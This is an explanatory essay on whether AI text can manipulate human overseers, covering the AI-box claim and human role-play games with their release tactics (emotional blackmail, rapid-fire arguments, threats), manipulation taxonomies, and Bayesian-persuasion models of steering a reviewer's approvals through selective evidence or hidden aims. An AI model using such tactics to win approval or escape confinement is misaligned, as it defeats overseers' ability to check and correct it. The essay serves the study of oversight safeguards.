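# Whether an AI system can manipulate its user through text alone, and what AI persuasion means for human oversight

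## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

AI persuasion occurs when text, speech or images from an artificial intelligence system change what a person believes or does. It became a practical subject with chatbots, which talk with very large numbers of people about money, health and politics. It also matters for oversight, in which the people responsible for an AI system check, correct or stop it. Much oversight relies on a human in the loop, a person who must approve a system's proposal before it takes effect. That person often knows the proposal mainly through what the system has written about it. If the writing can change the person's judgement, requiring approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears.

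### The 2002 claim

In July 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky posted *AI-Box Experiments* to an online mailing list (Yudkowsky, 2002). He was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an organisation concerned with machines more intelligent than humans. The post presents a dialogue between two unnamed speakers. The first proposes keeping a powerful AI in sealed hardware, with a single line of communication to its programmers, until they are satisfied that it is safe. The second replies that a "transhuman" AI, meaning one more intelligent than humans, would just convince the programmers to let it out. The second speaker argues that a mind that thinks both faster and better than humans "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal."

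The sealed hardware leaves the system with a text-only channel, meaning that it can affect the world only through the words a person reads. Security then depends entirely on the reader. The first speaker finds this reassuring because he "can always just say no". His opponent doesn't dispute that he can refuse, but replies that after the conversation he will no longer want to.

Yudkowsky repeated the dialogue on a web page that gave rules for testing the claim in role-played games, two of which he had already played. He restated the claim there without the "probably", called it a "very strong claim", and described the results of the games as "strictly anecdotal evidence". His only argument in the dialogue is the difference in ability between the two minds. He has kept to the view since. According to The Spectator, his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a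 new superintelligence that depends on humans at first and may have to manipulate them.

Philosophers who examined confinement also found its weakness in the people outside. David Chalmers considered the strictest version, an AI inside a simulated world from which nothing can leak. He judged this impossible, or at least pointless, because people must observe a system to use it, and whatever they observe affects them. They can also release it. A system in conversation with them could describe the diseases it would cure once released, and a vastly more capable one could work out from human texts which messages would persuade them to release it. Chalmers therefore wanted to stop information about humans from leaking in. Today's language models do not meet this condition, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing. Chalmers still favoured confinement for early systems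 because he considered it safer than giving them bodies.

*Thinking inside the box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, studied an "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warned that people remain open to traps and to social engineering (tricking someone into granting access), and that they may come to depend on the oracle. An overseer who depends on it too heavily to refuse it can be influenced without any clever argument. Armstrong nonetheless held that oracles are strictly safer than general AIs and that their makers can add further precautions. Bostrom suggested building several slightly different oracles and comparing their answers, which would expose a lie told by one of them but offer less protection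 against an error they share.

### Four claims of rising strength

"Take over a human mind" combines several claims that need very different evidence. The weakest, the opinion claim, is that text can shift an opinion. Newspapers and pamphlets showed long ago that text by human writers can do this. For AI, the open questions are how far its text shifts opinions and how long the shift lasts.

The decision claim is that text can lead a person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. People often change their opinions without changing their behavior, so a change in stated views cannot establish the claim. Researchers have to observe how readers behave and compare them with similar people who did not read the text.

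The resolve claim, which is harder to show, is that text can lead a person to make such a decision against his own interest and despite having resolved beforehand not to. One condition can hold without the other. A person who follows bad investment advice acts against his interest, but he has not resolved to ignore the adviser, as the programmer in the 2002 dialogue has.

Finally, the reliability claim is that a system can do all this to almost anyone, whenever the occasion arises. Yudkowsky's sentence comes close to it. His opponent's position, that no resolute person could be made to give in, is just as extreme in the other direction. A single resolute person giving in would refute that position but would hardly affect the reliability claim.

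However, oversight can fail even if a system cannot manipulate people reliably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system can talk a resolute reviewer (a person whose approval or judgement the system's work needs) into a bad approval once in 1,000 attempts. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. How many attempts a system is allowed and whether anyone notices the failed ones matter as much as its skill.

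### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Two papers by teams based mostly at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, provide a workable vocabulary. Seliem El-Sayed and Canfer Akbulut worked on both. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) presents a taxonomy of influence through text. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adapts that taxonomy for experiments.

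Persuasion here means any communication meant to change what a person believes or does. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as its opposite. The broader definition is practical because researchers can measure a change of mind before they have determined how the text produced it.

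Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation works by bypassing or impairing the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting the common tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Manipulation need not be hidden, and El-Sayed and colleagues include cases in which a message stirs an emotion that the person is aware of and that conflicts with their considered judgement. Deception is manipulation that works by deliberately causing a false belief. A message that plays on someone's guilt can manipulate without deceiving, because every statement in it may be true.

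Coercion works through threats or by removing options, without changing the person's view of the facts. In text, it is hard to separate from manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues say current systems cannot physically coerce people, but they count threats, such as threatening to end the conversation unless the user complies, as manipulative strategies. A confined system's threat also works only if the user believes the system can carry it out, and that belief may come from the system itself.

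Two points remain in dispute: whether manipulation must be covert and whether it must be intentional. Many philosophers hold that it must be covert, but others offer counterexamples. If the critics are right, a system can manipulate a reviewer even when he knows it is influencing him. On intention, Akbulut and colleagues write of "deliberately" circumventing someone's reasoning, but it is hard to establish that a language model does anything deliberately. The 2024 definition avoids this difficulty because it is based on the output. Under it, text is manipulative if it is likely to change minds by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to degrade the reader's decision-making.

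Three examples show how far these definitions reach. In each, a reviewer must decide whether a system may install a software update.

Suppose first that the system lists five real benefits and omits a known fault. El-Sayed and colleagues call this cherry-picking and classify it as a way of altering the environment in which someone makes a choice. No message can contain everything, and a reader who knows he is hearing from an advocate can allow for omissions. The list becomes manipulative when the reviewer takes it for a full assessment. If the omission serves to make him believe that no fault exists, it is deception, even though every sentence is true.

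Now suppose the system praises the reviewer's technical judgement before making its request. El-Sayed and colleagues' taxonomy lists flattery under trust and rapport, which they rate as an intermediate risk, because people listen more readily to someone they like, whether the argument is good or bad. Insincere praise is manipulative to the extent that it, rather than the argument, persuades the reviewer. An experimenter could measure how much the praise persuades by giving other reviewers the same case without it.

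The hardest example is sound advice from an adviser with a hidden aim. The system gives correct and complete reasons for the update, but recommends it because it will also widen the system's own access. The advice seems to meet the 2024 definition of rational persuasion, which requires facts and sound reasons, but it fails the 2026 account, which requires transparent goals. The 2026 account suits oversight better because a reviewer judges the adviser as well as the proposal, and a reviewer who does not know the aim cannot tell in which future cases the advice will stop being sound.

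El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence but also shames the client about his body. They also separate harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome, since one can occur without the other. Someone persuaded by good evidence may cook a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Likewise, a reviewer can reason well from the information he has and still approve something disastrous.

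### How experiments measure persuasion

In the usual experiment, participants rate a statement or a choice from 0 to 100. Some then talk with an AI system that argues for one side, and everyone gives a second rating. A change in rating alone is weak evidence of persuasion, because people's answers can shift on their own or because they guess what the experimenter hopes to see. Researchers therefore randomly assign participants to the persuasive conversation or a control group, so that the two groups differ only by chance at the start. The persuasive effect is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the control group, usually in percentage points.

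The meaning of a persuasion result depends on what the control group does. If its members chat with the same system about an unrelated subject, the comparison removes the effects of chatting itself and leaves those of the argument. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, control participants instead read static information cards that favoured one option, while the other participants exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a model. This comparison measures how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from a study that used an unrelated chat.

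An average change also doesn't show whose ratings changed. Suppose 100 people rate a proposal before and after talking with a model, and any rating above 50 counts as support. The control group's average rises by 2 points, but nobody in it changes sides. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What the 100 people did | Average rise | Persuasive effect | People who changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
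| All moved from 20 to 36 | 16 points | 14 points | 0 |
| 90 moved from 20 to 36, and 10 moved from 42 to 58 | 16 points | 14 points | 10 |
| 20 moved from 10 to 90, and 80 stayed at 10 | 16 points | 14 points | 20 |

A 14-point effect could therefore mean that nobody changed sides or that one person in five did. Simon cites a real experiment with more than 42,000 British participants, in which conversations moved political attitudes by around 10 points on average. He compares the shift to that of a bar customer who arrives mildly opposed to beer and leaves lukewarm about it, but still prefers white wine.

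For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues counted two outcomes separately. A belief "flipped" if the participant began on the side of 50 opposed to the model's goal and ended on the other side. It "strengthened" if the participant began at 50 or already on the model's side and moved further that way. They also recorded actions, such as giving up part of a bonus payment. Unlike ratings, these actions bear directly on the decision claim.

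They reported the outcomes as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If 40% of one group and 25% of the control group flip, the odds of flipping are 40 to 60 and 25 to 75, or 0.67 and 0.33. The odds ratio is 2, but the share who flip is only 1.6 times as large.

### From text to action

Approval is a yes-or-no decision based on a graded belief. If a reviewer approves every proposal she rates at 70 or above, and persuasion raises all her ratings by 14 points, her decision changes only on proposals she would otherwise have rated from 56 to just under 70. A small persuasive effect can therefore matter a great deal if many proposals are near the threshold, and hardly at all if the reviewer starts out firmly opposed.

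In this kind of oversight, the system writes, the person forms a belief, the person approves or refuses, and the system acts. Opinion ratings measure how the text affects belief. Experiments with petitions or money also measure the decision. No measure of persuasion captures the harm from a wrong approval, which depends on the permissions it unlocks and whether anyone can reverse the action. People may also approve out of haste or habit, without forming much of a belief.

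Some protections apply after the AI has written its text and before a person approves it. MIT Sloan, a business school, advises companies to train employees to recognise a language model's persuasive tactics and to encourage them to check facts outside the chat. It also recommends "judge agents", which are other language models that criticise the first one's output. Like Bostrom's several oracles, these give the reviewer a disagreement to look into, but also more machine-written text to judge.

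Laboratory conditions often remove such protections. Akbulut and colleagues invented the organisations in their study and prohibited participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody could look the organisations up. A reviewer at work, by contrast, may be able to consult a colleague, run a test or wait until the next day. But reviewers are also more exposed than the public in one way, because their job requires them to pay attention to the system. Simon doubts that persuasive AI will change society as much as some predict, partly because it is difficult to get people's attention.

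## The AI-box games: can a gatekeeper be talked into release?

The 2002 dialogue ends with an offer to settle the disagreement by experiment. No transhuman AI existed, so a person had to play one. In an AI-box game, one player plays a confined AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who has sole power to release it. They communicate only by text, and the gatekeeper usually believes beforehand that nothing could make him give in. The games therefore address the resolve claim unusually directly, although the gatekeeper's stakes are mostly fictional.

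### How the game works

Yudkowsky played the first two games with only two agreed rules, secrecy and a minimum length of two hours. He wrote a full protocol afterwards, and says he had voluntarily followed its rules for the AI player in both games.

Under the protocol, the players publicly announce the game and the sum that the AI player will pay if the gatekeeper refuses to release him. They then meet in a private chat channel. The AI player may argue, lie, threaten and promise whatever he likes, but he may not offer real-world incentives. He can offer the gatekeeper a fictional cure for cancer, but not a real $100. The gatekeeper can respond with logic, nonsense or flat refusal, and can drop out of character, but he has to keep talking until the minimum time is up. The gatekeeper wins if he has not released the AI by then, although the game continues if the AI player can persuade him to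 stay.

A release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly and voluntarily, so the AI player can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question. Afterwards, the players publish only the outcome unless both consent to more.

Yudkowsky also agreed to play only against people who proposed confinement as a real safeguard against transhuman AI and who said they could not imagine such a system persuading them.

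### The reported results

The wiki article *AI-box experiment* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that after people offered him thousands of dollars to play, he played three more games, winning one and losing two. A personal web page, *AI-Box Experiment*, gives his total as three releases and two refusals, which implies that both 2002 games ended in release.

Most other accounts come from LessWrong, a discussion forum whose members take a strong interest in the risks of AI. The most active player there was the pseudonymous Tuxedage, who described a September 2013 win in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* and reported further games over the following months. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, by another member, pinkgothic (2015), includes the transcript of a win. Datawitch's *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a defeat from the gatekeeper's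 side, and Double's *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* describes a failed attempt.

The outcomes below rest on the players' own reports.

| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | Release |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | Release |
| After July 2002 (three games) | Yudkowsky | Not named | Higher sums | One release, two refusals |
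| January 2013 | Tuxedage | MixedNuts | Not stated | Refusal |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Not stated | AI player conceded |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 more on release | Release |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 in total on release | Refusal |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $300 to play, $750 in total on release | Refusal |
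| Late 2013 (two games) | Tuxedage | DEA7TH; anonymous | Not stated | Two releases |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | None | Release |
| Undated | Ra | Datawitch | None | Release |
| Undated | Double | DaemonicSigil | None | AI player gave up |

Yudkowsky secured release in three of five games, or 60%, but five games are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Even if every game had the same chance of ending in release, the 95% interval for that chance would run from about 23% to 88% by the Wilson method, a standard choice for small samples, and from 15% to 95% by a more cautious exact method. The results are therefore compatible with gatekeepers usually refusing or usually giving in.

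The calculation also assumes that the players were a random sample, which they were not. Yudkowsky picked opponents who held a particular opinion, and Tuxedage accepted the highest bidders. Most of the later gatekeepers belonged to one forum, whose members already took seriously the idea of a dangerous AI arguing for its release.

Nobody knows how many games went unreported. A commenter on Datawitch's post had won as gatekeeper without writing it up, and wondered whether others had done the same because such a win seemed too predictable to mention. Missing gatekeeper wins could greatly inflate the release rate. The table has 8 releases in 15 games, or 53%. Adding a hypothetical 60 unreported gatekeeper wins would lower the rate to 8 in 75, or 11%. In September 2013, Tuxedage described wins by the AI player as rare exceptions among a great many games.

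The money at stake may have mattered too. Among the games by Yudkowsky and Tuxedage whose stakes are at least roughly known, gatekeepers released the AI in all three with $40 or less at stake, but in only one of the five with more. If the stakes made no difference, all three low-stakes games would be among the four releases about 7% of the time by chance. This is weak evidence, especially since anyone who looks for a pattern in so few games is likely to find one. Still, the gatekeeper who gave in at higher stakes later wrote that he had intended to be indifferent to the money and had played to see the methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win.

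### What happened in the conversations

The transcript that pinkgothic published shows most clearly how a gatekeeper gives in. The gatekeeper, Tarwedge, regularly role-played with pinkgothic over text. He put the AI's chance of winning at 0%. For about two hours he controlled the conversation, asking one question after another so that the AI player had little time to argue.

The argument that eventually worked had three parts. The AI complained that confinement was sensory deprivation, which was cruel and would gradually damage its ability to think. It then said that its keepers could repair the damage by restoring it from a backup. The third and most distressing part was that they might already have done so, perhaps many times, and it would not remember. The AI begged Tarwedge to tell it that it was the first copy. He asked a few more questions, then released it. As pinkgothic later understood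 him, he had either run out of arguments for keeping it confined or lost track of them.

The players had agreed that the AI would lose if it was still confined after two and a half hours. Tarwedge released it after two hours and 32 minutes, and then admitted that he had not thought to check the clock. The game shows that a person absorbed in a conversation can forget a safeguard that is entirely under his control.

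Other features make this win less impressive. Tarwedge's computer restarted and lost part of the log, which the players reconstructed from memory. A third party who reviewed the game accepted the win but objected to the agreed backstory, in which competent engineers had built the AI. She thought it might have made Tarwedge slightly more trusting, though probably not enough to decide the outcome.

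Tuxedage planned his win over SoundLogic in much more detail. He researched his opponent's personality and ethical views and prepared 30 to 40 possible lines of attack, including logical arguments, pleading and emotional blackmail. He expected to have time for seven or eight at most. He delivered them quickly to keep SoundLogic from considering any carefully. A tactic meant to deny someone time to think is manipulation in the sense used here, however good the individual arguments are.

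SoundLogic later said that, after a fair bit of thought, he no longer stood by his decision. He thought his state of mind had lasted too long to be a momentary lapse, and he compared it to a phase that Tuxedage had induced in him. The length of such a phase matters for safeguards, because if release is immediate and irreversible, the AI needs to change the gatekeeper's mind only briefly. A delay before release would have given SoundLogic a chance to change his mind back.

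Double, playing the AI, threatened to send the gatekeeper, DaemonicSigil, hours of disgusting text, assuming that no one can reason their way out of disgust. DaemonicSigil replied "Acknowledged." The threat was a bluff, and Double, with nothing else prepared, eventually gave up. Tuxedage lost to an anonymous gatekeeper who had read his earlier posts, knew that he relied on scripts, and used deception to disrupt them. Tuxedage said this was the hardest gatekeeper he had faced in his first four games as the AI.

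Gatekeepers' confidence beforehand was a poor predictor of whether they would release the AI. Tarwedge gave the AI no chance of winning and SoundLogic gave it 1%, or 10% after hearing about Tuxedage's earlier games, and both released it. Alexei gave it 2% and the anonymous gatekeeper less than 1%, and both refused. Tuxedage predicted no better, rating his chances against the two who refused at 90% and 85%. Alexei concluded that failing to think of a persuasive argument is very weak evidence that none exists. The same caution applies to a reviewer who is sure he would notice an AI system trying to influence him.

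### Rules that help one side

Several of the rules put the gatekeeper in a weaker position than a real overseer would accept. He must stay in the conversation for the full minimum time, even if he feels his judgement slipping. Tuxedage also required gatekeepers to pay attention and respond properly, because the original rules let them browse the web during the game and answer every message with "k".

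The gatekeeper also may not consult anyone, though he can ask the AI to rebut advice from imagined friends. If he asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed and resume the argument at once. Yudkowsky suggested versions with a committee of gatekeepers but said he had no time to run them himself.

The AI player also decides the result of any test, which may be a large advantage. If the AI supplies a cure for cancer, the gatekeeper cannot report that it killed the patients. If he inspects the AI's source code, the AI player tells him what it contains. Before his game against Tuxedage, Alexei worried that the AI player would invent a backstory in which the AI was almost certainly safe, so the two agreed that the gatekeeper would decide the facts instead. Alexei won, but believed he would have lost under the original rule. Under that rule, the gatekeeper is in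 much the same position as a real reviewer who knows about a proposal only from what the system has written and cannot run an independent test.

Other rules help the gatekeeper. He can refuse without giving a reason, even if he agrees with everything the AI says, and he has the final word in any dispute over the protocol. Perhaps his greatest advantage is that his opponent is only a human, who types slowly and has only a few hours.

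The rule against trickery also favors the gatekeeper, because a real system wouldn't need his informed consent. Yudkowsky gives the example of a gatekeeper who accepts a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device, a machine that builds things at molecular scale. A real AI could use such a machine to escape, but accepting the blueprint doesn't count as a loss in the game. In one game that an AI player reported losing, the gatekeeper had already given the AI access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and let it release nanobots into the atmosphere. That gatekeeper would have failed against a real system, given what it could do with those permissions.

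### Secrecy

Yudkowsky says he keeps the transcripts secret because anyone who read a winning argument could say it would not have worked on them, overlooking that the AI player might have chosen a different argument for them. Tuxedage, who tailored his arguments to each opponent, gave the same reason for withholding his logs.

Because the transcripts are secret, outsiders cannot tell what persuaded the gatekeeper. He may have accepted an argument within the story, or decided that a reported release would make people take AI risk more seriously. The players may also have made an arrangement outside the game. *AI-box experiment* also criticizes the secrecy. Yudkowsky's rules forbid real-world inducements, but without a transcript nobody else can check that the players obeyed them.

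Privacy also serves another purpose, because a gatekeeper who knows that the transcript will be public has a reputation to protect and so an extra reason to refuse. Ra, who won against Datawitch, said that their conversation would probably have gone differently if they had expected others to read it. One commenter on Datawitch's post proposed having a trusted third party read the log and answer a few specific questions, such as whether the AI player had offered a bribe. Tuxedage had already done something similar by asking previous gatekeepers to read his logs and confirm that he had followed the rules, but they belonged to the same small circle of players, so their independence was limited.

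### From human players to more capable systems

The games matter for AI because people of fairly ordinary ability have talked determined gatekeepers into release using text alone. A more capable system could do whatever those people did, and more, so a determined gatekeeper is not a secure barrier against it. Datawitch makes a modest version of this argument, calling human wins at least weak evidence because the AI player has such heavy handicaps.

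The reports make it plausible that a human player can talk a gatekeeper into release. One real case is enough to support this, and anyone can read pinkgothic's transcript. Unreported games in which the gatekeeper refused do not affect this point.

It is much less clear that releasing a fictional AI resembles releasing a real one. A player who agrees to release the AI knows that nobody will be harmed. He may be curious, sympathetic to the other player or simply tired, and he loses little by giving in. A real gatekeeper who feared a catastrophe would have a much stronger reason to refuse.

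The difference can also work the other way, because a real gatekeeper could be easier to persuade than a player. As a commenter argued in *AI Box Role Plays*, someone playing to win can disregard every consequence inside the story. If the AI offers to cure a disease, the player has no patients to think about, whereas a real gatekeeper would have to weigh patients' lives against the danger of release. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the success rate in the games cannot be treated as either a high or a low estimate of the rate in real confinement.

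Inferring machine ability from human ability requires separate evidence, because a system can surpass people at mathematics or programming without being better at persuading them. The human players also had advantages that a confined system might lack. pinkgothic drew on a friend's trust, and Tuxedage could research his opponent before the game. On the other hand, Datawitch points out that an AI might have read years of a person's private messages, and might talk to its gatekeeper for eight hours a day instead of four hours once. Controlled experiments can measure how well today's systems persuade people compared with skilled human persuaders.

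The argument applies to one person deciding alone in a single conversation. A commenter on Tuxedage's report proposed adding delays, requiring several gatekeepers to agree unanimously, and hiding some of them from the AI. Others replied that a superintelligent system could keep up the pressure across breaks, or work out what copies of itself were telling the other gatekeepers. The games give no evidence either way because each had a single gatekeeper.

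No published game appears to have had a language model play the AI against human gatekeepers under these rules. Using a model would overcome one of the main limits on the evidence, which is that few people want to play the AI. After playing, pinkgothic was physically shaking and expected never to do it again, and Tuxedage raised his price to $3,000, plus another $3,000 if he won, in the hope that nobody would pay. A language model could play hundreds of games against gatekeepers recruited at random and offered real money to refuse. If 60 of 100 such gatekeepers released it, the 95% interval for the release rate would run from about 50% to 69%, compared with 23% to 88% for Yudkowsky's five games. A control group that spent the same two hours chatting with the model about something else would show how many people release an AI out of boredom or curiosity.

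## A truthful adviser and a rational judge: a model of selective information

Economists have studied how an adviser who never says anything false can steer the decisions of a listener who reasons perfectly, by choosing what she gets to learn. Human weakness could explain the defeats of many gatekeepers in the AI-box games, who faced lies, pressure and fatigue, but this listener has no such weakness.

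*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard model of selective information. Its main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The judge's prior is the probability she assigns to guilt before seeing any evidence, and her posterior is the probability she assigns afterwards. A signal is any procedure whose result depends at least partly on the truth, such as a forensic test. The judge uses Bayes' rule to get from her prior to her posterior, comparing how often a result would occur if the defendant were guilty with how often it would if he were innocent.

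### The prosecutor's inquiry

Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and both the prosecutor and the judge know this. The judge considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. He decides which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but the law requires him to report the results in full.

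If he doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If he runs a perfect inquiry, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. He does best with a less accurate inquiry that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A blood test would work this way if every culprit had the blood type found at the scene and three in seven innocent suspects shared it.

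Half of the 60 flagged defendants are guilty, so the judge's posterior probability of guilt for each is exactly 50%, and she convicts all 60. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent. She knows that 70 of the 100 defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the inquiry to maximise convictions, but convicting is still her best response to each flag.

The inquiry leaves her average suspicion unchanged. Her posterior is 50% in 60 cases and zero in 40, which averages to her prior of 30%, as Bayes' rule requires. But her verdict depends only on whether her belief reaches 50%, so the prosecutor raises it to exactly 50% in as many cases as possible and concentrates the evidence of innocence in the rest.

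The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's inquiry. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right 70 times out of 100. With it, she correctly convicts 30 defendants and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right 70 times. She cannot do worse on average than with no adviser, because she can always ignore him. The model therefore supports the decision claim, that text can change what a person does, but not the stronger claim that it can make her act against her own interest. The persuasion harms the 30 innocent defendants she convicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms its audience in real life, limited rationality may be the reason.

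### A ceiling on approvals

The same arithmetic applies to a reviewer who decides whether an AI system may carry out its proposals. Suppose a share p of the proposals is safe, and she approves a proposal only if the probability that it is safe is at least t. The system's objective is to get every proposal approved.

If p is below t, the reviewer will approve at most a fraction p/t of proposals. Her average belief across all proposals must equal p. If she approves a fraction q of them, those contribute at least q × t to that average, and the rest cannot contribute less than zero, so q × t cannot exceed p. The system reaches this limit by recommending every safe proposal and just enough unsafe ones to bring her belief about recommended proposals down to t.

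| Probability of safety she requires | Highest approval rate | Unsafe approvals per 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 30 |
| 70% | 43% | 13 |
| 90% | 33% | 3 |
| 99% | 30% | Fewer than 1 |

The table assumes that 30% of proposals are safe. Raising the required probability of safety from 50% to 90% nearly halves the approval rate, and almost all of the proposals no longer approved are unsafe.

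A higher prior has the opposite effect. If 45% of proposals are safe and the reviewer requires 50%, the system can win approval for 90% of all proposals. Once the prior reaches her threshold, she approves everything by default, and the system's best strategy is to tell her nothing that could change her mind. A system with a good record can therefore more easily get a bad proposal approved, unless the reviewer raises her standard as her trust grows.

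The judge may even gain by announcing a stricter standard than she needs. If she could bind herself to convict only when she is at least 90% sure of guilt, the prosecutor would have to design a more informative inquiry, and she would reach the right verdict about 97 times in 100 instead of 70. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that when both sides can commit in this way, and one action is the worst for the adviser, full disclosure is always a possible equilibrium. *Information Bargaining* (2025) tested a related idea on language models in 87 settings and found that the adviser's advantage comes partly from being the first to propose terms. In practice, though, if no available test can establish safety with 90% confidence, a reviewer who holds to that standard will refuse safe proposals as well.

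### What the judge must know

The ceiling depends on several assumptions. The adviser and the judge share an accurate prior, the adviser offers no bribes or threats, and the judge updates correctly. Most importantly, the judge knows how the adviser selected the evidence.

Suppose she does not, and the prosecutor truthfully tells her in each case that the defendant was in the city on the day of the crime. A judge who understands that this is true of every defendant learns nothing and acquits, but one who thinks it came from an inquiry that separates the guilty from the innocent may convict all 100. The 60% limit then no longer holds, even though the prosecutor has not lied. The reviewer in the earlier software example made the same error by mistaking a list of benefits for a full assessment.

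A wrong prior also does damage. If the reviewer believes that 30% of proposals are safe when only 10% are, the prosecutor's 3/7 rule will lead her to approve about 49 in 100, of which only 10 are safe. She can partly protect herself by counting how many proposals the system recommends. If she has good independent grounds to think that 30% are safe and the system recommends 60%, at least half of its recommendations must be wrong.

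The model also requires the adviser to report what his inquiry finds. American law comes close to requiring this of prosecutors, since the Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* that withholding material evidence favourable to the accused violates due process. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if the adviser may conceal results, provided that the judge knows which inquiry he ran and can verify whatever he reports. They also prove that no other form of communication would give the adviser a larger gain against a rational listener, so p/t remains an upper limit even when he cannot commit to anything.

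*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models an adviser who runs one public test and may then run private ones and hide the results. In the paper's example, the listener has three options. For a reviewer deciding how much access to give an AI system, these could be refusal, limited access and full access. She grants limited access if she thinks the system is at least 1/3 likely to be safe, and full access if she thinks the probability is above 2/3. Suppose the public test leads her to put the probability at 1/2, so she would grant limited access. The system can then privately run a decisive test and report the result only if it is good. It gets full access if it is safe and keeps limited access if it is not.

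A reviewer who suspects the adviser of hiding test results will read silence as a bad sign, so the public test will persuade her less. Dai and colleagues show that her suspicion can keep the adviser below the ceiling, but only if she is unsure how many extra tests the adviser could run. If she knows the number, the adviser can prove it has hidden nothing by running that many uninformative tests and disclosing them all.

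A reviewer's simplest defence is to gather her own evidence. When the judge convicts, she is exactly at her threshold, so even slight independent evidence of innocence would change the verdict. A prosecutor who expects her to check would have to leave a margin by flagging fewer innocent people.

### Silence as bad news

Older work is more encouraging for the reader. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and, independently, Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* studied a sender who already has the relevant information and can withhold it but cannot lie about it.

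Suppose a system has a safety score from 0 to 10 that it can prove but not fake. A system with a 10 does best to disclose it. The reviewer can then infer that a silent system scored 9 or less, which makes disclosure worthwhile for a system with a 9. The same reasoning applies to an 8, and so on down the scale. Only a system with a zero has no reason to disclose its score, so the reviewer treats silence as a zero. Economists call this process unravelling.

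*Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, gives two conditions for the result. The reader must know that the sender has the information, and disclosure must have no cost. If the system might never have taken the test, one with a poor score can stay silent and pass for untested. Disclosure may have a cost if, for example, the proof would expose confidential code. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that full disclosure remains possible as long as the cost is small enough that disclosing never leaves a sender worse off than if the audience assumed the worst.

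Real audiences do not always penalise those who withhold information. Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) describes research in which top business schools were the least likely to publicise their rankings and the highest-rated restaurants did not display their hygiene ratings, so anyone who took silence as a bad sign would have misjudged both. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI developers in a crowded market can win users with signs of trustworthiness and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) instead of output that is easy to verify.

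A reviewer who is sceptical of silence also cannot recover information that nobody collected. Grossman and Milgrom's sender already knows the answer, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor decides what anyone will find out. The reviewer can demand every test result the system has and still miss a fault that no test looked for. She would do better to choose some of the tests herself, or to have someone with no stake in approval choose them.

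### Shorter answers

Another safeguard limits the form of the answer. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that a system that can only answer questions is arbitrarily intelligent, has the goal of escaping, and could write at least one message that would eventually get it released. Their "low-bandwidth" design lets it answer only yes or no, or choose from a list of answers that people have checked in advance.

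Bits measure how many different messages are possible. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and each further bit doubles the number of possible messages, so 5 bits allow 32 messages and 10 bits allow 1,024. A free-form message of 1,000 letters and spaces can carry up to about 4,750 bits. People can inspect 32 messages beforehand, but not every possible page of text.

Short answers can add up, however. A thousand yes-or-no answers hold as much information as about 210 characters of free text. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine two systems that each supply 5 bits of the answer to a question with 1,024 possible answers. Every 5-bit message may be safe by itself while some combination of two is dangerous. They recommend checking and rewarding the first answer before asking for the second. A single system that answers many questions must maximize only its reward for the current answer, or it could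 spread a harmful message over several answers.

Limiting the AI to a short answer rules out most of what happened in the AI-box games, including the plea that persuaded pinkgothic's gatekeeper, but it does not change the p/t ceiling. The prosecutor's inquiry has only two results, flagged or not flagged, and Kamenica and Gentzkow note that an optimal signal never needs more results than the listener has actions. One bit is therefore enough to steer a decision between approval and refusal. The short format protects the reviewer from argument and emotional pressure, but not from a biased choice of when to say yes.

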